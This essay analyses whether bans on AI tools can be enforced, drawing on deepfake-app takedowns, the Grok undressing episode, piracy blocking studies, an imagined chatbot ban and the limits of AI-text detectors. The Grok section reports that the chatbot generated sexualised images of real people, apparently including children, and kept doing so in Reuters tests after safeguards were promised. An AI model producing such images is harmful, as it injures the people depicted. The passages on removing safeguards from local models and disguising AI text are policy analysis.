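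A supplier can sometimes shut down a site worldwide by withdrawing its service. The largest website for deepfake pornography closed in May 2025, announcing that a critical service provider had cut it off and that it had lost data. To push suppliers to act sooner, California has since January 2026 allowed public prosecutors to sue companies that keep providing essential services to a deepfake pornography business after receiving evidence of what it does.

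App stores can remove tools quickly but may let them in again. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in pictures. Apple removed 28 and Google suspended several. Both companies already prohibited such apps, so they had failed to enforce their own rules. The removals stopped new downloads. Apps that relied on their makers' servers could also stop working for existing users if the makers shut those servers down.

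Payment companies have influenced the supply of models for home use. In May 2025 a large repository of image models banned all models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had already counted nearly 35,000 such models available for download, which had been downloaded about 15 million times since late 2022. The ban could not remove the copies people already had. The news site 404 Media later reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to another repository. The models did become harder for newcomers to find, which may matter more than how many copies remain on experienced users' computers.

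British law also gives repositories a reason to act on complaints. A company that stores a user's illegal model commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. It doesn't have to inspect every upload, but ignoring a report is a legal risk. After the Australian regulator warned that people were misusing models hosted on Hugging Face, the American repository tightened its terms.

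Developers can reduce the problem before they release a model, but testing whether it can make illegal images could mean creating one. The Guardian's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools’ ability* reports that Britain therefore plans an exception that will let approved companies and child safety organisations examine models and check their safeguards. Testing is more useful for hosted models than for local ones, because users may be able to remove a local model's safeguards.

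Device makers could help enforce a ban on some offline use. In September 2026 the British government announced that it would require technology companies to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices (DCMS, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). A phone's operating system can check a picture without an internet connection. The plan covers children's devices, and extending such checks to every adult's computer would be far more intrusive.

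### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it in public posts to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

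Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed the next day, but the blocks were a weak way to stop people from using it. The *Guardian* found that people in both countries could still use Grok through X, which remained open, and that a VPN also got around the block.

The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have been more useful as a threat. X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers the day before Indonesia acted. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised further safeguards. But Britain's regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general had opened one on 14 January, so nobody can tell how much the two blocks contributed to X's changes.

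The changes to Grok were also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested the chatbot later in January, it still produced sexualised images in most cases, even though they told it that the people in the pictures had not agreed. Even so, xAI could change what millions of users could do by altering one service, and governments could test the result themselves. Governments have no such way to change or test a model on someone's computer.

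### Would this work against ordinary AI use?

A person who uses a banned chatbot to draft a letter or fix a program leaves investigators much less evidence. The recipient of the letter has no reason to complain, and a platform that scans it would find nothing illegal. An undercover officer can buy proof of the offence only if the user sells AI services.

Police would therefore have to prove that the person had the model. That would be easy once they had the computer, because a useful language model is a file of several gigabytes. If a scan for such files also took 15 seconds, scanning 30 million home computers would take 125,000 hours, or a year's work for about 70 officers, not counting travel or time spent unlocking the machines. The main obstacle is that officers would need a legal reason to enter millions of homes. They might suspect someone because of a download record or a tip from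 a former partner, but most users would leave no sign that singled them out.

Enforcement against child abuse images also depends on voluntary help. Technology companies scan for the images, charities search for them, and banks look for payments, because almost everyone agrees that the material should not exist. Many of these organisations would oppose a ban on ordinary chatbots or use the chatbots themselves. A government could compel some organisations to help enforce it, but it would get fewer tips from the public.

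A possession offence would still deter some people. Companies would delete the files, and so would many individuals who do not want to commit a crime. But the offence would have to be far broader than Britain's, which covers models made for a criminal purpose and not ordinary image models. Under a general ban, people who had downloaded a program when it was lawful would commit an offence by keeping it, and the police could prosecute only a small fraction of them.

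### The Senate bill against Chinese AI

On 29 January 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China. DeepSeek had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store days earlier. The bill did not mention downloads, but critics pointed out that an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could be importing them.

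The bill borrowed its criminal penalties from export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum sentence would have been four times the maximum for Britain's offence of possessing a tool made to produce child abuse images, and longer than the sentence the man in Bolton received.

Even these penalties might not have stopped a determined user. Suppose a million Americans kept Chinese models on their computers and prosecutors convicted 100 of them a year. Each user's chance of conviction would be one in 10,000 a year, so the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $100 a year. The freelance programmer in the first section gained $130 a month, or $1,560 a year, from a local model. The threat of prison would deter some people who would risk the fine, but judges would be unlikely to impose anything near 20 years for using a program that writes code.

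The bill would have had more effect on Hugging Face, which could not have risked offering Chinese models to Americans. Americans could still have used Chinese repositories unless the government blocked those too.

The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and it has not come to a vote. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The House committee chairs' proposal of November 2026 is much narrower, covering federal contractors and sensitive infrastructure.

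## A worked example: a national chatbot ban in a democracy

Long before chatbots existed, lawyers debated whether a country could control what its people do online. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that laws tied to territory fit the internet badly. An internet address has no necessary link to a place, and too many messages cross borders for officials to inspect. A determined user can also appear to be in another country. They thought efforts to control this traffic were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. To succeed, a state would have to cut itself off from the network or impose its will on all of it. They proposed that governments mostly let internet users make their own rules.

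Goldsmith (1998) replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that a state does not need to reach a foreign supplier. It can act against users, network operators, software and banks inside its borders, which makes the forbidden activity more expensive. Some people will still evade the law, but "regulation need not be perfect in this sense to be effective".

Goldsmith and Tim Wu developed this argument in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a review of the book, recounts one of their main examples. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could not single out French visitors, but it had assets in France that the court could seize, so it withdrew the auctions altogether. Kerr thought Goldsmith and Wu had chosen favourable cases, and he listed nine in which the law had largely failed, including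 online gambling, which was illegal in every American state but still attracted millions of Americans.

Johnson and Post's argument implies that anyone who wants a chatbot badly enough will get around a ban with a VPN. Goldsmith's implies that the large providers will obey the ban and most people will not bother to look for a way around it. Both can be right, because the first concerns determined users and the second everyone else, but neither side considered local models.

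### What happened when Britain blocked piracy sites

Piracy is a good test of Goldsmith's view because democracies have tried to stop it through court orders. British courts ordered the main network operators to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared frequent users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If the frequent users changed their habits more after a block, the block was the likely cause.

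The 2012 block sent people to other piracy sites and to VPNs, with no lasting increase in legal viewing. After the 2014 blocks, people who had used the blocked sites visited legal subscription services 7 to 12 per cent more than they otherwise would have. The researchers think the results differed because someone who loses one site probably knows another, while someone who loses dozens has to search for a new one and learn to trust it.

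An earlier working paper, *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), found that its panel's visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 88 per cent, from 86,735 to 10,474. Total piracy among people who had used those sites fell by only 22 per cent, because the blocked sites had received only about a quarter of that group's piracy visits.

Both studies followed people for only three months after each block, and the American film industry's trade association helped fund the research programme. Netflix and similar services also helped the blocks work by giving people a legal way to watch much of the same material. A ban on all chatbots would leave people no such substitute. But a few companies account for most chatbot use, so a government could reach more of the market with fewer orders.

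Sweden instead tried to deter users with a law of April 2009 that made it easier for copyright holders to identify people who shared files illegally. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that the law cut internet traffic by 16 per cent and raised music sales by 36 per cent in its first six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. According to The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010), only a handful of cases had reached the courts after a year.

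### Eight measures in an imagined country

Imagine a country with 10 million adults, 4 million of whom use chatbots. It has an open network and independent courts. Parliament bans all chatbot use, and the government adds eight enforcement measures one at a time. Each of the first seven leaves a share of the remaining users still using a hosted chatbot:

users left = 4 million × share left by the first measure × share left by the second, and so on.

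The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. Where possible, each low estimate comes from a case where a similar measure worked well, and each high estimate from a case where one worked badly.

| Measure added | Share who carry on | Users left, low (millions) | Users left, high (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Orders to providers | 53–90% | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Removal from app stores | 90–100% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
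| Payment rules | 95–100% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Network blocking | 78–100% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Action against relays | 95–100% | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Limits on VPNs | 70–100% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Penalties for users | 84–100% | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Control of model downloads | 0–50% of those who stopped return through local models | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The low column overstates the ban's effect because it counts every measure in full, although the measures overlap. For example, a website block does not affect someone who already uses a VPN. The high column is based on everything after the first order failing, which is also unlikely.

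**Orders to providers.** The low estimate follows China's Instagram block, which cut the number of active users by 47 per cent. The high estimate follows the American age-check laws, after which total viewing of pornography fell by about a tenth. The orders cost the state little, but if 2 million people stop using a chatbot that each valued at $5 a month, they lose $120 million worth of use a year. Providers and users could challenge the orders in court as a restriction on free speech.

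**Removal from app stores** makes chatbots harder to find without disabling them. Britain's 2013 piracy blocks similarly left file-storage sites open but blocked some of the pages that linked to them. Danaher and colleagues found that visits to the storage sites fell by about 1.4 per cent for each extra monthly visit people had made to the blocked sites. Somebody who had made seven such visits would therefore have used the storage sites about a tenth less, which gives the low estimate. The high estimate reflects Russia, where VPN use kept growing after Apple removed 25 VPN apps. The main drawback is the loss of lawful software, since search and office apps now contain chatbots too. The makers of those apps could ask a court whether the ban covers them.

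**Payment rules.** These rules can deter only paying users. No study has isolated their effect, so the low estimate assumes that one user in 20 subscribes and that all subscribers stop using chatbots. The high estimate assumes that subscribers buy from resellers instead, as Chinese programmers do. Banks can see which company receives a payment but often not which product it is for. Blocking payments to Google or Microsoft would therefore also cut off customers' storage and email, and the companies could sue over the lost business.

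Network blocking has had mixed results. Piracy fell 22 per cent after Britain's 2014 blocks, but after the 2012 block users mostly moved elsewhere. The equipment need not be expensive, since Russia's far more ambitious filtering costs 137 rubles (less than $2) per resident a year.

Blocking the wrong sites may cost more than the blocking equipment. Under Italy's Piracy Shield system, network operators must block an address within 30 minutes of a copyright holder reporting it. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues found that the system had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites, many of which shared an address with a blocked one. Prado, one of the researchers, notes that critics also blame it for disruptions to Google Drive. Owners of wrongly blocked sites would have a strong case for compensation or a court order.

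**Action against relays.** Chinese police action and the fear of it may have closed up to a quarter of the relays that could be found online. If a fifth of the remaining users depend on relays and a quarter of those lose access for good, the number of users falls by 5 per cent. The high estimate assumes that those who lose access find another reseller, as Chinese customers still could. Police would need trained investigators and warrants for payment records, and they could do little about a relay run from abroad.

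**Limits on VPNs.** In a Russian survey, 30 per cent of VPN users said new restrictions had made VPNs much harder to use. The low estimate assumes all of them would stop using VPNs, although they were evidently still using them when they answered. The high estimate assumes no fall, because overall VPN use in Russia rose. The limits would break companies' connections to their offices and suppliers. They would also affect journalists, their sources and anyone else with a lawful reason to hide their location, so a court would examine them closely.

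**Penalties for users.** Sweden gives both ends of the range, a 16 per cent fall at first and almost none after six months. The government would have to keep bringing cases to sustain the effect. If it fined 1,000 of 1.8 million users $1,000 each a year, the average fine per user would be only 56 cents a year. Each case might also require a search warrant and an expert to examine a computer. Some people would still stop at once. Swedish internet traffic fell by 30 per cent the day after the new law took effect, before anyone could have been punished under it.

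The government would have to make repositories stop offering model downloads before the ban began, or people would download copies while they still could. Researchers and software companies would lose tools they use for other work. Courts would also have to decide whether publishing a model's weights is protected speech.

This last measure can only limit a problem that the earlier ones create. People who lose a hosted chatbot may be able to run a local one, an option that people who lost Instagram did not have. After American pornography sites closed, about half of the viewing time that did not continue through VPNs moved to sites without restrictions. The high estimate applies the same share to local models. That share is probably too high, because switching to a local model takes a large download rather than one click, but nobody has measured how many people would switch.

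### The assumption that matters most

If every measure lands halfway between its low and high effect, and nobody switches to a local model, 1.8 million people keep using hosted chatbots. The number of users has then fallen by 55 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time shows which estimates deserve the most attention:

| Assumption changed | Users left (millions) |
|---|---|
| Response to the orders to providers | 1.3 to 2.3 |
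| Effect of VPN limits | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Effect of network blocking | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Share of those who stopped who switch to a local model, from none to half | 1.8 to 2.9 |

The result depends most on how many people switch to local models. If half of the 2.2 million people who gave up hosted chatbots ran a model at home, total use would fall by only 28 per cent, even though the government had closed the same services. The result would probably also change over time, because small models keep improving. Most people might find them disappointing in the first year of a ban but good enough by the third.

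Among the measures with better evidence, the orders to providers matter most. Their effect depends on how many foreign companies refuse to obey and how many people already know how to use a VPN. The government could learn a lot about both before spending money on filters.

### What the courts might allow

Goldsmith argued only that states have the jurisdiction and practical means to regulate the internet. He expressly set aside limits from constitutions and human rights law. Those limits matter here because the most intrusive measures are also the most likely to fail in court.

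European courts ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve that aim, and causes only proportionate harm. In 2009 a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because of one page it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. A doctoral student lost access to his own academic site. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the block violated his freedom of expression. The Turkish authorities had not considered whether they could block only the offending page.

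The US Supreme Court has also rejected broad restrictions on internet use. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down parts of a law meant to protect children from indecent material online, because they also restricted what adults could say and read. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), it struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. If a state cannot bar convicted offenders from social networks in general, it would struggle to justify barring every adult from chatbots.

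A narrower ban has better prospects. In January 2025 the same court upheld a law that required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or lose access to the American market. The judges accepted the government's concern about a foreign rival collecting Americans' data, and the law did not restrict other video apps. A ban on one foreign chatbot could rest on similar reasoning.

In the imagined country, the courts might uphold the orders to companies but strike down the VPN limits and the penalties for users. The halfway estimate would then rise from 1.8 million to 2.3 million hosted users. To show that a harmful measure is proportionate, the government would also need evidence that it works, but for most of the eight measures the high estimate is no effect.

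### Why AI-text detectors cannot identify the users

The government might try to identify chatbot users from their writing. Current detectors are good at telling wholly human text from wholly AI-written text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested them on reviews of scientific papers. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero, also commercial, caught 95.8 per cent and flagged 1 per cent of the human ones.

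Mixed writing is harder to classify. When AI had only polished a human's review, the detectors labelled about 3 per cent of the results as AI-written. Those would be false accusations if the law allowed polishing, but if it banned all chatbot use, the detectors would have failed to label the other 97 per cent as AI-written.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on summaries of academic papers. The same two detectors flagged none of the 306 original summaries from before ChatGPT, but they flagged 9 to 15 per cent of recent ones. Nobody knows how many of the recent summaries were written with AI, and a prosecutor would face the same uncertainty. One detector flagged 27 per cent of recent theology summaries but only 2 per cent of those in chemistry, so people in some fields would come under suspicion more often than people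 in others.

Users can also disguise AI text. In the study by Karr and colleagues, the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of the AI texts after automatic rewriting. Saha and colleagues used a different method of disguise, and the detectors still labelled at least 87 per cent of fully AI-written reviews as AI or mixed. A detector might therefore catch careless users but miss those with a better tool for disguising text.

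Even a very low error rate would produce many false suspects in a whole population. If officials checked one piece of writing a week from each of the roughly 8 million adults who did not use a chatbot, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 8,000 false alarms a week, or 416,000 a year. A detector that raised no false alarms in a test of 306 texts could still have a true rate of about 1 per cent, ten times higher.

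Even a correct result would be weak evidence, because it would not show who had used the chatbot or whether they had used it lawfully on a trip abroad. Many people also use chatbots without producing any text to check, such as when they ask for a recipe. To collect the texts, the state would have to read private letters and messages.

Detectors are more useful for measuring how well a ban works overall. Bao and colleagues could compare ChatGPT use between countries because they had thousands of papers and knew their classifier's approximate error rates. A government could use the same method to estimate changes in chatbot use from public writing, but it could not use an overall estimate to convict an individual.

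### Mass use and a few dangerous users

Whether a 55 per cent fall counts as success depends on why parliament passed the ban. Kerr makes this point about online law in general. Copyright law can work with modest compliance, because artists and studios need only enough paying customers to make new work worthwhile, but other laws fail unless almost everyone obeys. He adds that the general public is easier to influence than a few people determined to break the law.

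If parliament wanted people to rely less on chatbots, 2.2 million fewer users would be a substantial result. The government could ignore programmers who use VPNs and concentrate on default settings, app stores and large providers. It could also drop the most intrusive measures and keep most of the benefit.

Suppose instead that parliament feared 100 people who might use AI to help carry out a serious attack, and that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. Without a ban, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the ban stopped these people at the same rate as everyone else, 45 would remain and the chance would be 36 per cent. But they would have unusually strong reasons to get round it. If only ten gave up, the chance would still be 60 per cent.

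To bring the risk below 5 per cent, the government would have to stop 95 of the 100. None of the eight measures has been shown to come close to that against determined users. A ban could even make these people harder to find by pushing them to local models, since the providers of hosted chatbots might report a dangerous request.
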